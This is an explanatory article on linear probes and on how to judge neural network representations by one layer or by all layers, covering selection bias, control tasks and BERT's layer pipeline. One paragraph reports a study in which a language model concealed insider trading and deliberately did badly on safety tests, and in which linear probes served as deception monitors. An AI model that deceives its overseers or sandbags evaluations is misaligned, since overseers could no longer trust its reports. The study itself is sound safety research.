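# Judging a neural network's internal representations by one layer or by all of them

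## Layers, linear probes and what makes a representation useful

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Each later layer computes another list from the previous one, and the last produces the output, such as a label for a photograph or a probability for each word that could come next in a text. The list a layer computes from an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, also called a hidden state. For example, GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each representation, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measured both of these small language models.

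People who work with these networks often care more about the representations than about the output. One reason is that representations can be reused. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans, for example, can run them through a large network that someone else trained on other images, keep the representations, and fit a very small classifier on top. Another reason is that people want to know what information the network has extracted from its input, and at which layer. In both cases, they have to decide which layer to look at and whether one layer is enough.

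### What a layer adds

Most large networks today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and images into patches, and it holds one vector, meaning one list of numbers, for every token at every layer. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which works on each token separately. The layer then adds its result to what was already there:

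h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the representation after layer l, and f(h(l)) is the update, or displacement, that the next layer computes from it. Each layer has its own f, and because of attention, the update for one token also depends on the vectors of other tokens. ResNet image networks have the same additive form. Adding up the updates from every layer gives h(L) = h(0) + f(h(0)) + f(h(1)) + … + f(h(L−1)), so the final representation is the input's first vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and points out that whatever one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer deletes it.

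When a layer makes only a small update, the representations before and after it overlap heavily, so twelve layers do not provide twelve independent representations of an input. Subtracting the representation before a layer from the one after it gives exactly what that layer added. A researcher can study the accumulated representations or the individual updates, which contain different information.

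### Probing one layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the representations of a finished network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted one at every layer of several image classifiers. The procedure has changed little since. In the form that Belinkov (2021) sets out in general terms in *Probing Classifiers*, and that Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) followed in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, it goes roughly like this:

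1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the procedure can change it. Run every labelled example through it and store the token vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Reduce the token vectors of each example to a single vector h. This step is the readout. Odonnat and colleagues take the mean over the image patches or text tokens.
3. Rescale each coordinate of h, so that large coordinates do not dominate the fit.
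4. Fit a matrix of weights W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) gives a probability for each label. (The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one.) The fitting lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training examples.
5. On examples that played no part in the fitting, count how often the most probable label is the correct one. That fraction is the test accuracy.

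With ten labels and 768 coordinates, the probe has 7,690 numbers to fit, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 Small. Its loss is also convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. When the property is a quantity rather than a category, the probe is a linear regression instead of a classifier, and its score is usually R², the share of the quantity's variance that it predicts.

The probe is kept linear because a more flexible one might learn the task by itself, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe rather than the representation. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who assigned labels at random so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, as they should, while the gap tended to be small for nonlinear probes.

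The way a probe combines information across tokens can greatly affect its score. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to predict whether a language model that reasons at length would end with a harmful answer. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Taking the maximum over all tokens gave 92.5% on average, the mean 91.3%, and the last token alone 72.0%. Their probes were small nonlinear ones over several layers, so these numbers do not directly apply to a linear probe on one layer. But two studies that disagree about which layer is best may differ only in how they pooled the tokens.

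An accuracy or an R² also means little alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing every score between a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input could predict. In one experiment, a small transformer had to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed in character, the R² for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the distance between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the representation got worse. Within a single dataset, all layers share a floor and a ceiling, so this correction doesn't change their ranking. Comparing raw scores across datasets is much less safe.

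### Three things "useful" can mean

A high probe score shows that an outside user can read a property from a layer. This is called decodability, and it is all the hospital needs for its scans. Most claims that one layer is "better" than another are about decodability.

Researchers studying the network itself usually want to know whether it relies on the property to produce its output. A probe cannot show this, because it is trained separately and the network does not use it. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a property took the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. In the philosophical literature, *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal to build reliance into the definition, so that a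 pattern of activity counts as representing something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. To test for use, researchers have to alter or remove something inside the network and observe the output. The layers that matter most by this test often differ from those a probe picks out.

Representations can also be used to detect unreliable outputs. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, measured how far an image's path through the layers departs from the usual path for its class. This surprise score does not identify what is in the image, but adding it to a standard detector of unfamiliar images, which uses only the final representation, lowered the false positive rate in 131 of 152 comparisons.

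So a measure can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another, and even for a single purpose, how well it works may depend on the dataset. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares two ways to pick the correct answer in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark. A linear probe on one middle layer succeeded on 68.6% of the questions, and a classifier using the displacements between all layers succeeded on 62.2%. But earlier work had found that displacement classifiers hold up better on benchmarks absent from training. The suggested reason is that a single layer's state also encodes the wording and format of an answer, which may correlate with correctness in one dataset but not in another.

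### Why a later layer can be easier to read

It may seem odd that accuracy should ever rise with depth. A layer computes its result from the previous layer's result and has no other access to the input, so it cannot know anything new. The data processing inequality makes this exact. Write I(Y; X) for the mutual information between a label Y and an input X, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other (Shannon information, after Claude Shannon). Then

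I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h(1)) ≥ I(Y; h(2)) ≥ …

Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion as a table of hexadecimal codes. The table contains at least as much information as the picture, but it would not help a person recognize the lion.

For language models, Shannon information is even less useful for ranking layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard text-generating transformers almost surely send different prompts to different vectors, and they found no collision in billions of comparisons on six models. If the whole prompt is recoverable from every layer, then every layer holds the same Shannon information about any property of the prompt, though coarse rounding of the numbers can break this guarantee.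 (The inequality applies to all of a layer's token vectors together. A single token's vector can gain information because attention brings in material from other tokens. The last token's vector, for example, at first represents one token but ends up identifying the entire prompt.) Convolutional image networks, by contrast, seem to discard detail. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output with a linear decoder. Among layers whose filters span more than one position, they recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer of every network, but only 10% to 40% at the last layer in seven of the nine networks.

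What changes with depth, then, is mostly how easy the information is to get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this a definition. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss, −log of the probability of the correct label, that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it can reach when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

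I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

This quantity is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, but processing can increase it when V is smaller. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the message much more usable to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

The smallest example is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Two inputs each take the value −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the label records whether they differ.

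| x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₁ · x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | same | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | same | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | different | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | different | −1 |

Together the inputs settle the label completely, so they hold one bit about it. A linear probe computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Averaged over the two "same" rows, that score is b. Averaged over the two "different" rows, it is also b, whatever the weights, so no choice of weights can put one pair above zero and the other below. The cross-entropy loss is in fact lowest when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero and the probe gives each label 50% every time. That is one bit of loss, the same as with no input, and the usable information is zero. (A line drawn by hand can get three rows of the four right, but the loss on the fourth row outweighs the savings on the others.)

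Suppose a layer computes the product and adds it to an empty third coordinate, so that h(0) = (x₁, x₂, 0) becomes h(1) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). A probe with weight on only the third coordinate gets every row right. The Shannon information stays at one bit, while the information a linear probe can use rises from zero bits to one.

Earlier work on Wan 2.1, a video generator, found that a linear probe on a clip's compressed code could not distinguish physically plausible clips from implausible ones. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) computed one fixed nonlinear quantity from the same code, the size of local change from frame to frame. A linear readout of that quantity was correct for 78% of pairs of clips.

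The choice of V, the family of allowed readouts, can also reverse a comparison. In a model that generates human movement, Ghorbani predicted how well balanced the finished motion would be, either from the model's best layer or from the draft motion that the model computes from its layers. Linear probes did better on the layer, with an R² of 0.84 against 0.72 on the draft. Nonlinear readouts, tuned with equal care for both, did better on the draft, with 0.89 against 0.86. A claim that one layer is more informative than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which readouts are allowed.

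Usability can also both rise and fall across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a token's identity becomes harder for a linear probe to read towards the middle of a language model, then somewhat easier, then harder again near the end.

### Paths over depth, over tokens and over training

Instead of judging a layer by itself, researchers can follow the representation through all of them. They call such a path a trajectory, but they use the same word for paths over tokens and over training. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) indexes each hidden state by all three: its token position, its layer and the training step at which the researchers saved the model. The "probe trajectories" of Chrabąszcz and colleagues run over tokens, with a new estimate of harm after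 each piece of text. Garg's "learning trajectories" run over training. De la Jara and colleagues follow one image through a trained network from the first layer to the last, which is a trajectory over depth. The dispute about layers concerns only trajectories over depth.

Even when "trajectory" refers to change across layers, its meaning varies. De la Jara and colleagues use it for the ordered series of states. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which is about detecting whether one language model descends from another, defines it as the series of displacements. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) use it for probe accuracies at successive layers.

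Probe accuracies at successive layers are better described as a layer profile, which has one score per layer. Each score is computed without reference to any other layer, so shuffling the layers would leave every layer's score unchanged. A measure of change needs at least two neighbouring layers. Pandey and colleagues use several such measures, including the length of the path, which is the sum of the sizes of all the displacements, and its curvature, which is the average angle between one displacement and the next. The XOR network shows that displacements of the same size can accompany very different changes in probe accuracy. Its profile jumps from chance to perfect, and its single displacement has length 1 for every input. If the layer had set the third coordinate to a constant 1 instead of the product, the displacement would have had the same length, but the profile would have stayed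 at chance. In the image networks of De la Jara and colleagues, the size of the update and the gain in class accuracy peak at different layers.

Researchers must also choose whether to compare each layer's update or the accumulated states. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares accumulated states across all layers because later layers receive these states and never the isolated updates.

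The argument for judging a single layer is that anyone using a representation needs one vector, and a probe directly measures how useful that vector is. People usually take the vector from the final layer, but Odonnat and colleagues find that this layer is often not the best one. Pandey and colleagues object that probing treats each layer in isolation and can find only properties that someone thought to label in advance, whereas studying the shape of the whole path through the layers requires no labels. It is still unclear whether researchers can learn anything from that shape that they could not learn from a well-chosen layer, and whether they can at least use it to choose the layer.

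## The case for judging by one chosen layer

People who reuse a frozen network's representations plan to fit the same kind of classifier as a probe, so a probe score measures almost directly how well their classifier will work. If a linear probe on layer 20 labels 91% of held-out scans correctly, a hospital can expect about 91% accuracy from a linear classifier on that layer, as long as the new scans resemble the old ones. The length or curvature of a path through the layers can't be used to estimate accuracy until someone shows that the two are related.

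Probe scores also have a unit and a chance level, which path length lacks. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50% accuracy, so the baseline for chance is clear, though judging how good 91% is takes further baselines. Doubling every hidden state doubles the path length, but a probe on the rescaled coordinates scores the same.

Probing also takes little compute. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but they could read saved representations from disk at 6,000 per second, so fitting many probes took little longer than one pass through the data. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), scanning every layer of a language model takes one forward pass and a handful of probe fits. After that, the deployed probe has to read only one layer.

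A successful probe on one layer also gives engineers a place to monitor the network. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unrelated chat replies, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies, which they still consider insufficient as a robust defence. Researchers can also intervene at a known layer, for instance by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the output. The best layer to read may not be the best one to steer, though, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the two separately.

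In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim such as "this network represents X linearly" is testable only if it names the layer, because it can be true or false only for a particular network, layer, property and dataset. They give the example of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at telling black stones from white (62% to 75% accuracy), but at the fourth of seven layers they reached 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone".

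The last argument concerns overfitting. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) points out that a linear classifier has little discriminative power of its own and so depends heavily on the quality of the representation. That power grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose someone has 5,000 examples with two possible labels and wants to probe Qwen2.5-1.5B. One layer provides 1,536 coordinates, and a linear classifier with that many will almost never fit 5,000 random labels perfectly. Joining all 28 layers gives 43,008 coordinates, more than there are examples, so a linear classifier can fit practically any labels, even random ones. Penalizing large weights or compressing the layers first reduces this risk. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about probes that read every layer, but only experiments can show whether they do worse.

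### From every layer to the last one

Alain and Bengio used probes to measure many layers rather than to find one good layer, and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Their main example was a ResNet-50 trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. On held-out images, the probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Inception v3, another image network, showed the same almost unbroken improvement. This surprised them because the training loss directly rewards linear separability of the classes only at the last layer, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

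The probes could also expose a fault. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut past the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes found no useful signal in the half the shortcut skipped.

The ImageNet experiments probed each network for the labels it had learned to predict. This is about the most favourable case for the last layer, because the network's own answer comes from a linear classifier on that layer.

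Self-supervised vision networks learn from unlabelled images, for example by matching two altered copies of one photograph. They have no class accuracy to report, so researchers needed another way to score them. At first, papers reported a probe score for each layer, as *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018) and *A critical analysis of self-supervision* did for AlexNet, an older image network. In 2020, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues called linear evaluation "widely used" in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and summarised their method, SimCLR, with one score. A linear classifier on its representations reached 76.5% on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) still uses this kind of evaluation, averaging the final layer's image tokens and fitting a linear classifier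 on 50 images per class.

The "last layer" can mean different things. Chen and colleagues train with a small extra network on the end, then remove it and probe what comes before it. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) joins the last four layers of its smaller model, which raises accuracy from 76.1% to 77.0%, but uses only the final layer of its larger one, where adding a second layer made almost no difference. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes the linear test for I-JEPA, another self-supervised method. The test combines both the last layer and the last four joined with several training settings, and reports the best of 24 classifiers. A published last-layer score can therefore depend on many choices that aren't apparent from the score.

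An older objection to linear evaluation is that its results can differ from those of fine-tuning, in which the user continues training the whole network. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared the two methods. Two partly self-supervised models were 1 to 2 points behind a supervised one after fine-tuning, but 4 to 5 points behind under linear evaluation. This matters to anyone who intends to fine-tune, but the case for a single layer is mostly about people who keep the network frozen, and the objection does not affect them.

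### Three ways to choose the layer

*PoseBench* (2026) says that in work on image models, most methods set the layer by convention or justify it with a brief ablation (a small side experiment). In practice, researchers choose the layer by one of three rules, each of which rests on an assumption.

Taking the last layer requires no labels and leaves little room for picking a flattering result. But it assumes that the user needs the same information that training concentrated in that layer. This is plausible when probing a classifier for its own classes, but much less so for a language model, whose final layer has to help predict the next token. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* scanned two small language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, for signs of social bias. Except on a test where every layer scored nearly perfectly, the last layer was never the best, and switching to the best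 one gained 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points.

A second rule fixes a relative depth in advance, such as halfway through the network. This also avoids searching for a good score, provided nobody chose the depth by looking at the test data. This rule relies on different networks doing similar work at the same fraction of their depth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives this some support, since the best layer for detecting truthfulness was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family it tested. But those versions share an architecture and most of their training. In the bias study, the best depth varied with both the model and the kind of bias.

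The third rule is to probe every layer and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for such decisions. This rule assumes that the validation data resemble the data the probe will be used on later. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* applies it to a model with 32 layers. Before scoring any evaluation set, it cross-validates a simple probe at each layer on the training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a harder test and chooses a layer by how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on other kinds. That criterion is better for someone who expects unfamiliar data.

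### Why the highest of many scores is too high

The validation set is there because the highest of several noisy scores is biased upward. Let a(l) be the true accuracy of a probe on layer l, the one it would have on unlimited test data, and let a(l) + e(l) be its measured accuracy, where e(l) is the luck of the particular test set. The luck averages out to zero for any layer fixed in advance. But the layer that comes out on top will tend to be one that had good luck, so

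E[max over l of (a(l) + e(l))] ≥ max over l of a(l)

If twelve layers all have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 800 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 800), or 1.4 percentage points. If their sampling errors were independent, the best of the twelve would score 82.3% on average. In reality, neighbouring layers overlap heavily and are tested on the same examples, so their errors are similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the best would average only 80.7%. With 159 test examples instead of 800, the two figures would be 85.2% and 81.6%. The upward bias in the best score shrinks when one layer is well ahead of the others, because that layer scores highest whatever its sampling error.

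This matters most when someone compares the best layer with the last. The best layer is chosen because it scored highest, while the last layer is fixed in advance, so even if all of a network's layers are equally good, one will usually seem to beat the last.

Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the bias. When data are scarce, researchers use nested cross-validation: they hold out part of the data, choose the layer using the rest, score that layer on the held-out part, and repeat with other parts. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this over 50 splits, selecting layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the rest. The procedure gives a fair score for whichever layer the rule chooses, but it does not show that layer 30 is special.

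Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much the correction matters. They probed 16 language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for eleven facts about the spelling of English words, such as the last letter or the number of different letters. Each task had about 800 examples. They divided the examples into three parts so that no word appeared in both the training and the test data. For each part, they used the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. The highest score over all layers exceeded the score from this procedure by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, or at most about two percentage points. This is roughly what the calculation above would suggest.

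Acharya and colleagues probed twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models did not get more chances to score well by luck, and the optimism did not grow with depth. They acknowledge that their selection was not fully nested. They chose the layer for each part of the data using scores from probes trained partly on that same part, so a stricter procedure might give a slightly different figure.

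The overestimate from choosing a layer by its test score can be much larger. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested six models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. They compared the highest test score over layers with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data, in 36 combinations of model, dataset and trained or random weights. The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output when chosen on test data but fell clearly behind it when chosen on validation data. For the LuMamba model on an Alzheimer's dataset, the intermediate layer was 0.006 AUROC ahead of the output under test selection and 0.139 behind it under validation selection.

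The difference is only partly luck in the formula's sense. It also grows when the layer chosen on the validation data is poor for the test data, which is likely here because the Alzheimer's test set consists of 159 five-second recordings from four people, and people's EEGs differ. Acharya and colleagues had more examples and drew all their words from one vocabulary, which probably explains much of the contrast. Choosing the wrong layer from a group of neighbouring layers often lowers the score only slightly. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best candidate layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the paper's measure.

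### Whether the layer or the probe deserves the credit

The standard objection to probing is that the probe may learn the task itself. Researchers mainly respond with control tasks, baselines from random networks, and limits on the probe's size. Each can help, but a comparison between layers must also account for flaws that vary with depth, because only those can reverse the layers' order.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one fixed random label for the probe to memorise. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one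 hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task are therefore almost no evidence about the representation.

Hewitt and Liang then used the linear probe to compare the two main layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018, along with an untrained network of the same type.

| Representation | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
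| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are more accurate, but probes on the second are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this to predict parts of speech, since many words nearly always have the same one. The first layer is still the better choice for simply labeling words, but someone who wants to know where the network computes grammatical roles from context has some reason to prefer the second.

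*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has one label in a control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the representation may make memorising easier. That is a problem when using control tasks to rank probes. When ranking layers, the representation's effect is closer to what we want to measure, because the probe stays the same and the control shows how much easier memorising is at one layer than at another. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, which counts the effort of learning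 the task as well as the final accuracy.

Researchers who compare layers have to run their control at each one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early steps work more often than states from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same step, separately for each task and layer, and subtracts a probe's AUROC on the shuffled labels from its AUROC on the real ones. The difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main results, averaging 0.26 to 0.28 in the two models.

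A layer's probe score can also be compared with the score from a network with random weights. In Alain and Bengio's experiment, the layers of a small digit-recognising network cut probe error from 8% to 2% even before training, so part of a good score can come from the architecture. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* lists the accuracy of linear probes trained on each layer of AlexNet to classify scenes, both with weights learned from ImageNet labels and with random weights.

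| AlexNet layer | Trained (%) | Random (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 34.8 | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 38.4 | 19.8 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 17.5 | 21.2 |

Layer 4 has the highest accuracy, but layer 5 has gained the most from training. Both leads are smaller than a point, so the example shows only that the subtraction can change the order. Jeon and colleagues found a larger difference in a model of their own, where an early stage beat the output by 0.202 AUROC at detecting imagined movements, even with the layer chosen on validation data. An untrained copy had the same peak, so the advantage came from the architecture, not training. However, a single untrained copy is an unreliable reference, because two random initializations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average.

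Limiting the size of the probe reduces memorisation with little loss of accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang cut their one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 97.2% while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Some researchers reject such limits because, as Spiridonov and colleagues note, a probe that is too weak underestimates what the representation contains.

Limiting a probe's size also does less to make comparisons between layers fair than it seems to. The layers of convolutional networks have very different widths. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random coordinates from each probed layer of Inception v3, which was a quarter of some layers and less than 1% of others, and they concluded that there was no simple fair solution. Probes of equal size are easy to arrange in a transformer, because its layers normally all have the same width, but this may not make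 the comparison fair. ELMo's two layers also have equal widths, and the same linear probe still scored 6 points higher at memorising random labels from the first layer than from the second.

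## The case for summarising probe scores over all layers

Peters and colleagues, who built ELMo in 2018, did not choose between its layers. ELMo holds three vectors for each word: one that is the same in every sentence, and the outputs of two layers that take the context into account. A classifier for a new task received a weighted sum of all three:

h = γ · (s(0)·h(0) + s(1)·h(1) + s(2)·h(2))

A softmax produces the weights s(l), so they are positive and sum to one, and γ rescales the weighted sum. Training fits the weights and γ together with the classifier, so the classifier can use mostly the first layer for one task and mostly the second for another. Peters and colleagues wanted better classifiers, but the weights also give a crude measure of how useful each layer is for each task.

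Researchers who build on this idea still use a probe, with its labels and known chance level, but they look at the results from all the layers. Here is the accuracy of a probe at each layer of three invented five-layer networks, on a question with two equally common answers.

| Profile | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Highest | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
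| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

These networks have the same best-layer score, but they differ in ways that matter to a user. With network A, the user can stop the computation after layer 3, and any of the last three layers works equally well. With network B, choosing a layer one away from the best reduces accuracy to chance. With network C, using the last layer by habit gives up three quarters of the possible gain over chance.

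The mean over layers also avoids the upward bias of a best score, because nobody picks it for being high. But it is only slightly less noisy than a single layer's score. In the earlier example of twelve equally good layers with a correlation of 0.9, the mean's standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, against 1.4 for a single layer. The mean is also of little use to someone who needs one vector, because every weak early layer lowers it even if a later one is excellent. Summaries that measure where in the network a property becomes readable are more interesting.

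### Centre of gravity and expected layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used two such summaries to study BERT, a language model from 2018. The first takes the weights of an ELMo-style mix, fitted for one task, and computes their centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

If a 24-layer model's mix gives equal weight to the embedding (layer 0) and every later layer, its centre of gravity is 12. A higher number means that the task draws more on late layers. But very different weights can give the same number. A mix with half its weight on layer 1 and half on layer 5 has a centre of gravity of 3, as does a mix that uses only layer 3. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Neighbouring layers overlap so much that training can often move weight from one to the next with little effect on accuracy, and a layer whose vectors are twice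 as long needs only half the weight to contribute as much. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) plots the full set of weights for each task next to the centre of gravity. It adds that the weights suggest an order of processing but do not directly measure how similarly two tasks use the layers.

The other summary relies on accuracy instead of weights. Tenney and colleagues fit a series of probes, where probe number l reads a mix of layers 0 to l. Write S(l) for its score. The gain from letting the probe read one more layer is Δ(l) = S(l) − S(l−1), and the expected layer is the average position of these gains:

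expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose profiles A and B in the table came from cumulative probes like these, starting from layer 1. In A, the gains are 0.1 at layer 2 and 0.3 at layer 3, so the expected layer is (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3) / 0.4 = 2.75. In B, the whole gain of 0.4 comes at layer 5, so the expected layer is 5. The expected layer therefore distinguishes two profiles with the same maximum and final score.

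It helps to rearrange the sum. If the first probe reads only layer a and the last reads everything up to layer L, then

expected layer = a + Σ (S(L) − S(l)) / (S(L) − S(a)), summed over l from a to L−1

Each term is the fraction of the total gain still missing after layer l. For A, the fractions are 1, 0.75, 0 and 0, and adding them to the starting layer gives 2.75 again. So the expected layer is an area above the profile, and every layer's score affects it. The expected layer doesn't measure how large the gain is. A profile of 0.50, 0.51, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.54 also has an expected layer of 2.75, although no layer scores much better than guessing.

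Profile C shows how the formula can fail with ordinary probes that each read a single layer. The gains are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, so the numerator is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.5, the denominator is 0.1, and the expected layer is −5. A weighted average is only guaranteed to lie between its extremes when all the weights are positive, and here the late losses act as negative weights on the highest layer numbers. If the last layer had scored 0.5 instead of 0.6, the denominator would have been zero.

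Cumulative probes mostly avoid this problem. A probe that can read layers 1 to 5 can put nearly all its weight on layer 3, so network C should have cumulative scores of about 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and an expected layer of 2.25. The scores can still drop in the last layers, as Tenney and colleagues note, but usually not enough to produce a nonsensical expected layer. However, a property that fades after layer 3 looks the same in cumulative scores as one that persists to the end, so anyone deciding whether to use the last layer should also check the single-layer profile.

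### The dispute over BERT's pipeline

Older language software ran a series of programs in a fixed order. One labelled parts of speech, another parsed the grammar, and later ones found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and colleagues found that BERT's layers become useful for these tasks in roughly the same order, with parts of speech first and coreference last. In individual sentences, they also saw the model revise early decisions about a word using information from later layers, so the order held only on average.

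*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the analysis on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, probing both single layers and cumulative mixes of layers. It found that even within part-of-speech tagging, the useful information was spread over different parts of the network, which makes the pipeline look less orderly.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probing evidence and concluded that it does not establish a pipeline-like separation of surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge by layer. Their probe, GridLoc, also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds. With it, they found regularities that they considered stronger than those across layers, and they doubted that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

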